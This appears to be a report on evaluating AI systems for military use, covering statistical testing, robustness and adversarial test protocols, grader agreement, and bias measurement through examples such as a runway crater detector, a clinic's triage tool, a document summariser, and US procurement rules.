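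The failure rate may also vary between conditions. If only 20 of the 299 craters were on wet concrete, the test provides very little evidence about wet runways, and an enemy may well attack in the rain. If a grader catches only half of the summariser's omissions, finding none in 299 orders supports only an omission rate below 2%. And if the vendor updates the model the following week, the result applies to a version the department no longer uses.

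### Comparing two models on the same items

Suppose the headquarters tests two summarisers on the same 400 documents. The first produces 340 acceptable summaries (85%) and the second 352 (88%). If testers treat these as two separate samples, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.85 × 0.15 ÷ 400 + 0.88 × 0.12 ÷ 400) = 0.024,

and the 95% margin is about 4.7 points. The second model could be anywhere from 1.7 points worse to 7.7 points better, so the test seems to settle nothing.

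This throws away useful information, because both models had the same documents. The results for each document look like this:

| | Second model right | Second model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First model right | 332 | 8 |
| First model wrong | 20 | 40 |

The comparison depends on the 28 documents on which only one model succeeded, because the 372 on which both succeeded or both failed don't help to separate the models. The second model succeeded on 20 of the 28. If the models were equally good, each of the 28 would be as likely to favour one as the other, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as 20 to 8, in either direction, would be about 0.036. This is the exact form of McNemar's test. The margin of error for the difference also shrinks, to about 2.6 points, so the second model is probably between 0.4 and 5.6 points better.

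Testers can make this comparison only if they have the result for every item. If two programmes published only their overall scores, such as 85% and 88%, testers would have to use the wider margin, even if both programmes had used identical documents. Where the documents are secret, a list of item numbers with a pass or fail for each may be enough.

A *p*-value of 0.036 is still fairly weak evidence. If a department compared ten equally good models with each other, about two of the 45 pairs would have *p*-values below 0.05 by chance. A rerun could also change the result. In *AgentPersonaBench* (2026), two repeats of the same GPT-6 model on the same tasks differed by 1.1 to 2.3 points on average and by as much as 4.7.

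If testers run each item several times, they can compare how many times each model succeeds. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) does this with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences between paired results. It also uses McNemar's test to count tasks that change between succeeding in every run and failing at least one. A model that goes from two successes in five runs to four would improve on the number of successes but not on the number of tasks it completes every time.

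Detecting small differences in score takes many runs. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a calculation that, on a benchmark of 500 programming tasks, detecting a gain of 2 points takes about 9 runs and detecting a gain of 1 point takes about 36. Before paying for that many runs, the headquarters should decide whether it would buy a different summariser to gain one point. If it wouldn't, it can choose on price or security.

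### Whether the graders agree

All these calculations take the grades as correct. For summaries, somebody has to judge whether each one is acceptable, and two officers may disagree. Suppose they grade the same 100 summaries, each passes 90, and they agree on 90. That sounds good, but two officers who passed 90% at random would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. The scale on which the two engineers scored 0.8 for their crater labels is called Cohen's kappa. For the officers,

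kappa = (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

The engineers also agreed on 90 out of 100, but they scored higher because about half their patches were craters. The officers both passed 85 summaries and both failed 5, and each failed 5 that the other had passed. Their lower score reflects a real problem, because the rejected summaries matter most, and when one officer rejected a summary, the other agreed only half the time.

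Kappa and similar coefficients can also understate agreement when nearly every answer is the same. Jensen and colleagues used one to measure agreement between runs. DeepSeek's coefficient was 0.00 on questions about whether a state should pursue nuclear weapons, even though its five runs gave the same answer on practically every prompt. The answers varied so little that a few stray ones determined the coefficient. Reports should therefore include the table of agreements and disagreements along with the coefficient.

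AI graders are cheap enough to mark thousands of summaries, but their marks for the same summary can vary between runs, just as the tested model's output can. Marking with a fixed rule, where possible, removes one source of variation. *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), which tests models on particle physics software, uses a scorer that always gives the same output the same mark, so when 49 of 280 combinations of model and task switched between pass and fail over five runs, the change had to come from the models.

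Judging whether a summary has distorted an order probably needs more than a fixed rule. The International Network suggests using several AI judges, or correcting one judge's results with a smaller set of human grades. Suppose an AI judge passes 90% of 2,000 summaries. Officers then regrade a random 200 of them and pass 84%, where the judge had passed 90%. The judge's pass rate is about six points too high, so a better estimate for the whole set is 84%. The correction is only as precise as 200 human grades allow, and it has to be repeated for each model tested, because the judge might pass too many summaries written in one vendor's style and too few in another's.

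The officers should grade without knowing which vendor produced a summary or what the judge decided. They should also grade extra summaries that the judge passed, because an omitted limit on an order is most likely to go unnoticed in a fluent summary that has already passed. They should count these extra summaries separately from the random sample.

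## Testing robustness to changed conditions and deliberate interference

A margin of error covers only conditions like those in the test. If every test photograph of the runway were taken on a clear day, testers would not know how well the detector performs in fog, even with a margin of half a point. Testers measure robustness by changing the conditions and seeing how far performance falls.

Testers should report the effects of natural changes separately from those of an adversary's interference. Natural changes include fog, a scratched lens, a weak radio link, a missing laboratory result, and a dialect that a speech-to-text tool handles badly. Testers can estimate how often each occurs and calculate the system's average performance. Averages are much less useful against an adversary, who will look for the conditions in which the system does worst. A detector that fails on one photograph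 in a thousand may work well in varied weather but be useless against an enemy who works out what those photographs have in common.

The US Department of Defense's Responsible AI toolkit covers both changed conditions and deliberate interference. Its checklist, Tradewind AI's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, also includes questions about drift, poisoned data, human error and misuse. The department's manual requires tests of whether a system can survive attack to include data poisoning (tampering with the data used to train or test a model), evasion (deceiving the model) and attempts to extract information.

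Resilience is a system's ability to recover after a disturbance. A crater detector that works well over a weak radio link is robust, but it is less resilient if an engineer has to restart it whenever the link drops.

### How much performance a detector can lose

Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues (2026), in *SULAND_v2*, measured the loss on a task quite close to the runway detector's, which was finding small landmines on the surface in ordinary colour photographs. They trained 35 detectors on photographs from Italy and tested them on new Italian photographs and on American ones. All 35 did worse on the American photographs, but some lost far more than others:

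| Detector | Score, Italy | Score, US | Recall, Italy | Recall, US | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv12-Small | 0.908 | 0.470 | 0.847 | 0.397 | 401 |
| Faster R-CNN (ResNet-101) | 0.865 | 0.746 | 0.785 | 0.575 | 52 |
| RF-DETR-Large | 0.880 | 0.799 | 0.805 | 0.675 | 22 |

The score combines precision and recall, with a maximum of 1. In Italy, YOLOv12-Small had the best score of all 35 models and was 18 times as fast as RF-DETR-Large, so a buyer with only the Italian results would probably have chosen it. But in the US it missed 60% of the mines. A larger model wouldn't have reliably fixed this, since larger versions of the same detector often lost just as much performance.

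The study used only two types of mine, and every mine was inert or a replica. Terrain, light, camera angle and the look of the mines all changed between the countries, so the results don't show which change lowered performance.

Faulty labels can also look like a loss of robustness. In the dataset's first version, the codes for the two mine types were swapped in the American labels. Five detectors trained on that version averaged 10.1% on the American photographs. When Lekhak and colleagues corrected the codes and rescored the same outputs, the average rose to 35.0%. Testers should check the labels for each condition before they attribute a drop in scores to the model.

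The US Air Force also found in 2021 that an experimental target-recognition program was only about 25% accurate when the sensor and the viewing angle changed, according to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*.

### Choosing conditions and grading their severity

To find out which change does the damage, testers have to control the changes themselves. A draft standard from ISO (2025), the international standards body, sets out much of the procedure. For the runway detector it could go like this:

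1. **Describe the intended use.** The base lists the surfaces, weather, light, cameras and radio links that the detector will meet. Snow belongs on the list in Norway. At a desert base snow is outside the intended use, and the right response there may be to warn the engineers instead of marking craters.
2. **List what could go wrong.** Some conditions come from thinking through the mission, and others from failures that users have already reported.
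3. **Grade each condition in physical units.** One programme's "heavy fog" may be another's "moderate", but visibility of 500 metres is the same everywhere. The grades should run a little past the worst that the base expects.
4. **Set the pass marks** before anyone sees a result.
5. **Test the same craters at every grade.** ISO calls two cases that differ only in the condition of interest a minimal pair. With different craters in the clear and foggy photographs, a fall in recall might only mean that the foggy ones were smaller.
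6. **Change one condition at a time, then combine them.**

Testers can rarely get real fog when they need it, so they will often add it with software. If two programmes write their own fog software, their simulated fog will differ. CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025), a think-tank report, recommends that the department supply common, validated simulation tools, which may include shared models of environments and adversaries. Testers still need some photographs taken in real fog to check that simulated fog causes similar errors.

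They can then plot performance against severity. Suppose the runway detector gives these results as the radio link compresses the photographs more heavily:

| Size of compressed file, as a share of the original | Recall |
|---|---|
| 100% | 95% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 25% | 91% |
| 12% | 62% |
| 6% | 20% |

The average recall is 72%, which describes none of these conditions well. The plot shows a sudden drop in recall somewhere between 25% and 12%, so the base can immediately set the radio never to go below 25%, even if each photograph then takes longer to arrive. Testers should plot false craters too, because a detector could keep its recall high in poor images by marking every dark patch.

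### Sudden failures between the tested points

Testers can misread a severity plot if they join the points and assume nothing unusual happens between them. Standard test designs make the same assumption when they fit a smooth curve through the tested points and use the variation at those points to estimate how wrong the curve could be elsewhere. For a learned model, that estimate can be far too low, because the model may fail between the tested points.

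Suppose the runway detector fails only when the sun is between 30 and 31 degrees above the horizon, because the shadow in a crater then looks like a tyre mark. Testers who photograph craters with the sun at 20, 40 and 60 degrees will see excellent results. Taking a thousand more photographs at those angles would narrow the margin of error without revealing the problem.

Spreading the tests out helps, but it takes many tests to find a narrow band of failures. If the sun's angle can be anywhere between 10 and 60 degrees, the bad band covers 2% of the range. Testers would need 149 randomly chosen angles to have a 95% chance of hitting it at least once, by the same formula that gave 299 craters for a 1% miss rate. When several conditions vary at once, a narrow combination of them is even harder to hit.

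A search can find a detector's worst cases more quickly. Testers start with scattered test points, then test more closely around those where the detector was least confident or made a mistake. The Department of Defense's guidebook recommends such methods, in which each result determines the next test, for finding worst cases. It notes that the automated tools need an approved simulation to run in. Testers must leave the cases found this way out of the average, because they were selected for poor performance. If they were included, a more thorough search would lower the reported recall.

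Testers should also save the exact image files, because the model may give a different answer for a second photograph of the same crater in the same fog, and then nobody can reproduce the failure.

### Covering pairs instead of every combination

Conditions also interact. A detector might handle wet concrete and darkness separately but fail on wet concrete at night. Five conditions at four levels each give 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations, far too many for most programmes to test.

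Pairwise testing covers every pair of levels at least once. With three conditions at two levels each, four sets of photographs are enough instead of eight:

| Set | Surface | Light | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dry | Day | Low |
| 2 | Dry | Night | High |
| 3 | Wet | Day | High |
| 4 | Wet | Night | Low |

Any two columns contain all four possible pairs. For the larger problem, 16 sets can replace the 1,024. Each set still needs enough craters to measure recall.

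The saving depends on an assumption, stated in *TestifAI* (2026), that most failures need only a few conditions to occur together. The four sets above never include a wet runway at night with high compression, so the detector would pass the tests even if it fails whenever all three coincide.

Wan and Wang (2026), in *M3-Test*, checked how much such shortcuts miss by running every combination of image and wording changes. They put 1,500 questions to four vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They degraded the image in five ways (such as blur) and the wording in five ways (such as typing errors), each at four strengths, making 400 combinations per question. In one case, a model still answered "black" when only the image was slightly blurred or only the question had a few wrong characters, but answered "brown" when both happened together.

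The two strongest models, both from the Qwen family, failed under at least one combination of changes on 26–29% of the questions they had passed under each change alone, although they failed fewer than 0.6% of the combined tests. The 0.6% figure matters most to an office that meets these combinations at random, but an adversary who can choose the combination could cause failures on more than a quarter of these questions.

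Testing only the 25 most severe combinations also missed some failures. Of the questions that passed all 25, 11–14% failed under some other combination. This happened partly because the software generated the changes at each strength separately, so a stronger change might alter different letters from a weaker one.

Wan and Wang then compared ways of choosing 25 combinations to test:

| Method | Share of vulnerable questions found (Qwen models) |
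|---|---|
| Pairwise sets | 53–57% |
| Most severe combinations first | 65–68% |
| Combinations that had most often caused other models to fail | About 80% |

About 90% of the failures recurred when the researchers ran the tests again, while fewer than 1% of comparable passes turned into failures, so most of the failures were not due to chance. But the models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and the questions were about everyday pictures, so a defence product's figures could be very different.

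The last row of the table gives programmes a good reason to share records of their failures. A central team could keep a list of the combinations that defeated earlier detectors and add them to the pairwise sets for the next detector. Programmes should also test any combination that the mission makes likely, such as rain at night over a poor radio link, even if the pairwise sets leave it out.

### Finding errors without an answer key

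All these tests need labels, and labelling is slow. Metamorphic testing avoids labelling by changing an input and checking that the new output relates to the old one as it should. If testers turn a runway photograph upside down, the detector should mark the same craters in their new positions. If they insert a paragraph about catering into an order, the summary should still include the limit on the order's scope.

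Some changes to the input should alter the output. If testers change a deadline in the order from 0600 to 0900, the summary should change too. Without tests like this, a summariser that ignored deadlines would look stable.

Because the method needs no answer key, testers can use it on thousands of documents that no officer has read. But it measures only consistency, so a detector that never marks a crater passes every rotation test. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) adds that metamorphic testing doesn't account for the statistical nature of AI. The summariser's output varies between runs even when the document stays the same, so testers also need to run the unchanged document repeatedly. If the summary omits the limit in 3% of those runs and in 9% of runs with the catering paragraph, the paragraph raises the omission rate by about six percentage points.

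Back-to-back testing, which the manual calls differential testing, compares two models on the same inputs and treats disagreements as possible errors. If the clinic runs two vendors' tools on its 10,000 records and they disagree about 300 patients, a nurse can check those 300 instead of all 10,000.

Two tools can agree and both be wrong. If the first misses 20 patients who need an appointment and the second misses 25, including 15 of the same people, the nurse will find the 15 patients whom only one tool missed but not the 15 whom both missed. Tools trained on similar records will probably share more errors, so a low rate of disagreement isn't evidence of accuracy. The clinic should also have someone check a random sample of the records on which the tools agree.

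### Making attack results comparable

In adversarial testing, skilled testers try to make a system fail. Suppose they succeed in 5% of attempts against one vendor's detector and 30% against another's. The first detector may look much safer because its testers had two days and saw only its outputs, while the second's testers had a month and full access to the model.

RAND, a research organisation, approaches such attacks by asking what knowledge and resources an adversary would need, and cites researchers who found many published threat models unrealistic or contrived. A common protocol should answer the same question by fixing:

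- **Access:** whether testers see only the final output, the model's confidence as well, or its internal workings and training data.
- **Time and skill:** how many days the testers have, and what experience.
- **Budget:** how much computing they can use, and how many attempts they get at each target.
- **Permitted changes:** what an adversary could realistically alter, and by how much.
- **Success:** what counts as a failure of the system.
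- **Defences:** which safeguards are on, and whether the testers know about them.

Results can depend heavily on the number of attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, testers have about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts and a 63% chance in 100. Reports should give the success rate after 1, 10 and 100 attempts, so that a later buyer can compare results for the same number of attempts.

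Interference that hides one small crater succeeds against the model, but it may not succeed against the system if the engineers still choose a safe strip. A protocol could count both kinds of success separately. It should also count only craters that the detector found before the interference. Otherwise, a detector that already misses many craters will appear easier to attack than it is.

ISO's draft measures adversarial robustness by the share of inputs a model gets wrong when an attacker alters them by no more than a fixed amount. This test is easy to repeat and suits a common core. But a limit on changes to an image file doesn't correspond closely to what an attacker could do on an airfield, so high-risk systems also need a test with a realistic adversary.

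Ideally the same team tests every vendor's product, in varied order because testers get better with practice. Even then, a success rate of zero means only that this team failed within its budget.

### Recovery after a disturbance

Testers can measure resilience by causing a disturbance and recording how the system recovers. For the runway detector, they might cut the radio link for 30 seconds in each of 20 trials and record how long the system takes to give acceptable results again, whether anyone has to step in, and what it loses. One system might start processing the waiting photographs within ten seconds. Another might restart just as quickly but skip every photograph taken during the cut, so its map would show part of the runway as undamaged when the detector had never analysed it.

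The manual's definition of "reliable" includes quick recovery, so some programmes may report recovery results under reliability. A common report should list recovery separately.

Some systems recover through runtime assurance, in which a monitor checks the model's output and switches to a less capable but more dependable alternative when that output seems unreliable. At the air base, the monitor could send badly blurred photographs to an engineer. The guidebook tells testers to check that the monitor detects when the model is undependable, that the switch is fast enough, and that the alternative does the job in the cases it receives. Those cases will be the hardest ones, so an engineer who finds 93% of craters in ordinary photographs may do much worse on blurred ones. Testers should measure that instead of assuming the usual figure.

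### How the choice of rule decides the winner

Suppose two vendors each offer the air base a runway detector, and testers measure their recall in three conditions. The base expects to use the detector in clear weather 70% of the time, in fog 20%, and with a degraded sensor 10%.

| Condition | Weight | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 70% | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Fog | 20% | 0.81 | 0.80 |
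| Degraded sensor | 10% | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| **Weighted average** | | **0.855** | **0.822** |
| **Worst condition** | | **0.63** | **0.74** |

A's weighted average recall is 0.7 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.81 + 0.1 × 0.63 = 0.855. The base would buy A if it chose the detector with the highest average, but B if it chose the one with the highest worst-case recall. It would also buy B if it required a recall of at least 0.70 in every condition, because A's recall falls to 0.63 in one of them. If the minimum were 0.60, both detectors would qualify and the base would buy A for its higher average.

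ISO's draft also suggests calling a system robust if its performance drops by less than a set amount. Between clear weather and the degraded sensor, A loses 0.27 and B only 0.10. By itself, this rule is a poor way to choose a detector, because one that found half the craters in every condition would lose nothing and rank above both A and B.

The weights should be checked as carefully as the recalls. If fog stays at 20%, A keeps the better average until the sensor is degraded about 29% of the time. Degradation could be that common when the base uses the detector after an attack, because smoke, dust and damaged cameras will all be more common than in the peacetime records that probably produced the 10% figure. An enemy who knew about A's weakness could also try to make it worse.

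The worst-case rule often depends on the condition with the fewest photographs, so its result can be imprecise. If testers had only 50 craters for the degraded sensor, the 95% margin of error on the difference between A and B would be about 18 points, more than the 11 points that separate them. With 300 craters it would be about 7. Both vendors' detectors also have to be tested under the same list of conditions. A detector tested in twenty conditions will usually have a lower worst score than an equally good one tested in three, because each extra condition is another chance of a low score.

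The base's chief engineer should therefore choose the rule before seeing the results, and the report should give recall for each condition so that another base can apply a different rule. When a missed detection can destroy an aircraft, worst-case recall should normally matter more than a three-point advantage in average recall, which favours B. But a base that can send engineers out on foot whenever the sensor is degraded could reasonably buy A, because it would not rely on A in the one condition where A is clearly worse.

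## Testing for bias

A runway detector that works as well in smoke as in sunshine can still underestimate the width of every crater by half a metre. To find such a bias, testers need a reference to compare the output with, such as the crater's measured width. For medical flags, advice to governments and political questions, people disagree about the right reference, and the result depends on which one the testers choose.

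### Four kinds of bias

The four kinds matter to different degrees in the three purchases:

| Kind | Compared with | Runway detector | Clinic's tool | Summariser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical | The true value | Draws craters too narrow | Overstates every patient's chance of needing an appointment | Rounds casualty estimates down |
| Representation | The conditions or people in real use | Few wet runways in the data | Few records of older patients | Few documents with long annexes |
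| Fairness | Other groups of people | Hardly arises | Misses more women than men | Handles reports by non-native speakers badly |
| Ideological | No agreed reference | Doesn't arise | Rarely arises | Keeps the majority's view in a congressional report and drops the minority's |

Statistical bias is the average error:

bias = mean of (output − true value).

Suppose the detector's widths for 100 craters average 0.4 metres less than the tape measure's, and the errors have a standard deviation of 1 metre. The standard error of the average is then 0.1 metres, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. The vendor can correct the bias by adding 0.4 metres to every width. But a detector that draws large craters too narrow and small ones too wide might have an average error of zero, so testers should also plot the error against crater size.

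Representation bias is a fault in the data, such as a lack of photographs of wet runways at night, and testers can find it by counting the cases in each condition. A gap is only a warning that the tool may perform poorly in that condition. A tool trained on few older patients may still work well for them, and testers have to measure its errors on older patients to find out.

#### Skews that serve the mission

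Some skews are deliberate. The runway detector should mark a doubtful patch, because a false crater costs a few minutes and a missed one can cost an aircraft. If *p* is the chance that a patch is a crater, the detector should mark it whenever

*p* × harm of a miss > (1 − *p*) × harm of a false mark.

If a miss does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, the detector should mark anything with more than a 1% chance of being a crater. The base has accepted that most of the marks near that limit will be false.

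The probabilities should still be accurate. If the vendor inflates them as a precaution and the base also sets a low threshold, the skew applies twice and the engineers get a map with many false craters. Testers should therefore report the detector's calibration separately from its threshold, and record who chose the threshold and why. Without this information, a later tester may mistake a deliberate skew for a defect or accept a vendor's claim that a real defect was intended.

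### Comparing groups of patients

Testers look for fairness bias by making a separate confusion matrix for each group. Suppose a second clinic, where follow-ups are more common, buys a rival tool and tests it on 1,000 older and 1,000 younger patients. Twenty percent of the older patients and 5% of the younger ones need a follow-up. The tool has a sensitivity (another name for recall) of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10% in both groups.

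| | Older patients | Younger patients |
|---|---|---|
| Need a follow-up | 200 | 50 |
| Correctly flagged (TP) | 160 | 40 |
| Missed (FN) | 40 | 10 |
| Wrongly flagged (FP) | 80 | 95 |
| Correctly left alone (TN) | 720 | 855 |

Testers can compare the groups in several ways:

| Measure | Formula | Older | Younger | Name when the groups are equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | (TP + FP) ÷ everyone in the group | 24% | 13.5% | Demographic parity |
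| Sensitivity | TP ÷ (TP + FN) | 80% | 80% | Equalised odds, if false-alarm rates match too |
| False-alarm rate | FP ÷ (FP + TN) | 10% | 10% | Equalised odds, if sensitivities match too |
| Precision | TP ÷ (TP + FP) | 67% | 30% | Predictive parity |

The tool makes errors at the same rates in both groups, so by that standard it is fair. But its flags are right for two in three of the older patients flagged and for fewer than one in three of the younger ones. A nurse who treats all flags alike will waste far more calls on younger people.

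The vendor can't remove this conflict by collecting more data of the same kind. If *b* is the share of a group that needs a follow-up, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false-alarm rate, then the odds that a flag is right are

precision ÷ (1 − precision) = [*b* ÷ (1 − *b*)] × [*s* ÷ *f*].

For both groups *s* ÷ *f* is 8. For the older patients *b* ÷ (1 − *b*) is 0.25, which gives two right flags for every wrong one. For the younger patients it is about 0.053, which gives 0.42 right flags for every wrong one. As long as the two groups need follow-ups at different rates, a tool with equal error rates produces flags that mean different things for each group. The only exceptions are a tool that never raises a false alarm and one that never finds anyone who needs a follow-up.

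The clinic could raise the threshold for younger patients until a flag is right 67% of the time for them too. A typical tool with this performance would then find only about 24 of the 50 who need a follow-up and wrongly flag 12. The nurses would make fewer needless calls, but the tool would miss 26 younger patients instead of 10. Lowering the threshold for older patients would also close the gap between the two groups, but it would add hundreds of needless calls.

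#### Who should choose

Evaluators can't calculate which kind of equality matters more, because that depends on what happens after a flag. At a clinic, a missed illness usually does more harm than an unnecessary phone call, so equal sensitivity is a sensible choice. The nurses should also know that flags on younger patients are less often right. If the department used a similar tool to pick staff for security interviews, equal false-alarm rates would matter more, because a false alarm could damage a career.

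The medical director, who sets the tool's thresholds, should also make this choice, after hearing from nurses and patients and before seeing any results. Setting different thresholds by age is normal medical practice, but setting them by sex or race may raise legal questions, so the director should ask a lawyer first. The central team doesn't need to pick one measure for everybody, as long as every report gives all four counts for each group.

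#### Small groups and unreliable labels

Comparing groups takes many more cases than scoring a model overall. If a test of a medical screening tool includes only 20 women who need a follow-up and the tool finds 16 of them, the 95% margin on its sensitivity is about 18 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 90% and 80%, testers need about 200 people who need a follow-up in each group. At a clinic where 2% of patients need one, that would take 10,000 records per group. Several clinics could pool their counts if they used the same version of the tool and the same labelling rules. Testers should also name the groups in advance, because if they compare twenty equally well-served groups, one will probably look significantly worse by chance.

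The labels used to test a model can themselves be biased. *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines* (Choi, Choi and Jang, 2026) distinguishes bias relative to the world as it is from bias relative to the world as it ought to be. If doctors used to book fewer follow-ups for women than for men with the same illness, a tool that learned from those bookings would repeat the neglect and still pass every test that treated the bookings as correct. The clinic can avoid this by having doctors reassess a sample of records without seeing the patient's sex or the original booking.

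### What a count of findings can show

Testers can also ask many people to hunt for bias. In January 2025, the CDAO announced the results of such an exercise in military medicine (CDAO, 2025). More than 200 participants, including clinical staff and healthcare analysts, compared three popular language models on two possible uses, summarising clinical notes and advising on medical questions as a chatbot. Humane Intelligence, which specialises in evaluating algorithms, ran the exercise with the department's health agency and the office that buys its health record systems. The participants reported over 800 potential vulnerabilities and biases.

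That number is good evidence that clinicians can find problems in such models, and the examples may point to kinds of failure that no test designer had thought of. The CDAO did not say how many attempts the participants made, so the number cannot be converted into a failure rate. The rate would be one finding in ten prompts if they sent 8,000, but one in a hundred if they sent 80,000. Even a known rate would not apply to ordinary use, because the participants were trying to make the models fail.

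The total also mixes biases with other weaknesses, and trivial findings with dangerous ones. The CDAO's announcement did not break the total down by model, so a buyer can't use it to choose between the three models. If next year's exercise produced 400 findings, the department couldn't conclude that models had improved, because the exercise might have had half as many participants.

A later exercise could compare the faults found by two independent teams to estimate how many the participants had overlooked. If one team found 100 distinct faults, the other found 80, and 40 were the same, a rough estimate of the total is 100 × 80 ÷ 40 = 200. Together the teams would have found 140, leaving about 60 undiscovered. The true number is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the same obvious faults.

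A finding has lasting value when testers turn it into a repeatable test. If a participant noticed that a summary left out a woman's chest pain, testers could write 200 notes in two versions that differ only in the patient's sex, have the model summarise each version several times, and compare how often the summaries omit the pain. The CDAO planned to build benchmark datasets from the exercise and use them to evaluate future vendors.

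It had also run a bias bounty in spring 2024, which offered money for findings. Healthcare IT News describes the bounty as a search for unknown risks in language models, beginning with open-source chatbots. Payment probably attracts more people and more submissions from each, so the number of findings depends partly on the prize.

### Advice that changes with the country

A headquarters that uses a language model for foreign affairs also needs to check whether the model treats countries differently in the same situation. In *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on 400 expert-written scenarios, swapping the countries involved to produce 66,473 questions. In one scenario, a state has declared a border treaty void and must either accept the existing border or send troops to occupy the disputed area.

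When the choice was between force and no force, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 72B recommended force to the United States and the United Kingdom more than half the time. No model did so for China, India or Russia. The models also tended to recommend less intervention to China and Russia, though they recommended uncooperative policies to those two countries slightly more often. Some scenarios did not apply to every country, so the researchers repeated the analysis with only the scenarios common to all five, and the pattern hardly changed.

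The number of options affected the results. With two options, Gemini was among the more warlike models, but when the researchers added a threat of force as a middle option, it mostly chose that. All the questions were in English, and the models date from 2024. *Critical Foreign Policy Decision (CFPD) Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) later added DeepSeek V3, which was one of the more escalatory models. *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision*, a summary by CSIS, the think tank behind the benchmark, reports that all eight models recommended escalation more to the United States, the United Kingdom and France than to China and Russia.

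The pattern was quite different in the nuclear scenarios that Jensen and colleagues put to eight newer models. The models recommended a nuclear threat or strike most often to North Korea, in 31% of answers, and least often to the United States, in 10%. A department therefore can't assume that country differences measured on one subject hold on another. Because the scenarios and models had both changed, the results don't show that models have become less likely to recommend force to the United States.

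It is harder to say whether such differences are biases. Under their nuclear doctrines, Pakistan threatens early use and China rules out first use, so good advice to the two governments should differ. When the researchers reran a sample of the nuclear prompts, a quarter of the answers advising China mentioned its no-first-use policy. They concluded that they could not call the differences bias without a neutral reference point. This seems right, and is more cautious than the earlier 2025 benchmark, which used the word freely.

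#### Using votes as a reference

Choi and colleagues tried to use UN Security Council records as a reference. In one of their five tests, they asked four models to vote as each of the five permanent members on 66 resolutions that the Council had not adopted. A model scored +1 for voting in favour where the country had voted against, −1 for the reverse, and half a point either way for errors involving abstentions. A total near zero would mean the errors balanced out.

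All four models made France, the United Kingdom and the United States more supportive than they had been, with totals between 13 and 25. GPT-4o mini scored −30 for both China and Russia, but the other three models made China slightly too supportive. A department that tested only GPT-4o mini could have wrongly concluded that language models in general are biased against China.

Another test is less convincing. Choi and colleagues took resolutions that had passed, told the models that a permanent member had vetoed each one, and asked which member it was. Three models blamed Russia most often, and GPT-4o mini blamed the United States. The researchers counted any such clustering of answers as bias, because no country had cast a veto. But a model forced to guess would sensibly name a country that often opposes resolutions, and the researchers' own ranking from voting records puts Russia and the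 United States at or near the bottom on most of the Council's functions.

#### Testing the summariser

Single questions may miss biases that build up during a crisis. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) had three models direct forces in 90 simulated conflicts across three regions and counted the civilian targets they chose. Llama 3.1 averaged 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90. If Drinkall divided the simulations evenly, each model had only ten per region, which is enough to reveal large regional differences but not moderate ones.

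The headquarters has a simpler task. Its testers could write 200 reports about troop movements, change only the name of the country, and check whether the summaries keep the same facts and level of uncertainty. If the summariser changes "may be an exercise" to "is preparing to attack" for one country and not another, it has altered the report, and testers can identify that error without a theory of international relations. They should run each version several times and avoid country names that make a report implausible, such as a landlocked state in a report of a naval blockade.

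### The US rules on "unbiased AI"

The US government has its own rules on ideological bias. President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, the White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), on 23 July 2025. Agencies may buy only large language models developed according to two principles:

- **Truth-seeking:** a model must answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
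- **Ideological neutrality:** a model must be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The exception for users is useful to a defence department, which may want a model to argue like an adversary in a war game.

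The order's definition of DEI includes discrimination by race or sex, so checking whether a clinic's medical chatbot serves women worse than men does not obviously conflict with the order. But the definition also includes "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs", so it is less clear how officials would treat a vendor's attempt to close a gap the clinic found.

The detail comes from the White House budget office, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). Its memo M-26-04, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), dropped the words "such as DEI" from the neutrality principle. Agencies must ask every vendor for an acceptable use policy, a model, system or data card, guidance for users, and a way for users to report bad outputs. For some uses they may also ask about:

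- the system prompt, meaning the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question;
- content filters, and changes made to satisfy foreign regulations;
- the results and methods of the vendor's own bias tests.

Agencies should generally not demand the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract, and under the order the vendor then pays for removing the model.

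The memo expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB extends it. That is only about six months after the standard assessment framework is due, so the cross-functional team should design bias tests that would still be useful without the memo.

#### The contract templates

The US defence department issued templates for applying these rules on 20 October 2026, seven months after OMB's deadline for agencies to update their purchasing policies. The Vanguard USA, drawing on reporting by DefenseScoop, describes three attachments: a form for the buying office to choose its transparency requirements, standard wording for requests to vendors, and contract clauses. John Tenaglia, who oversees the department's contracting policy, wrote that compliance is mandatory.

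Contractors must reply within 15 business days to a written notice of an output that may break the rules, according to MeriTalk. The guidance also covers subcontractors who help to provide the AI. The reply may not correct the problem, and the vendor may have changed the model by then, so an office that sends a notice should save the exact prompt, output, settings and model version. It should also run the prompt about 20 times before sending the notice, because an occasional slanted answer needs a different correction from a consistent one.

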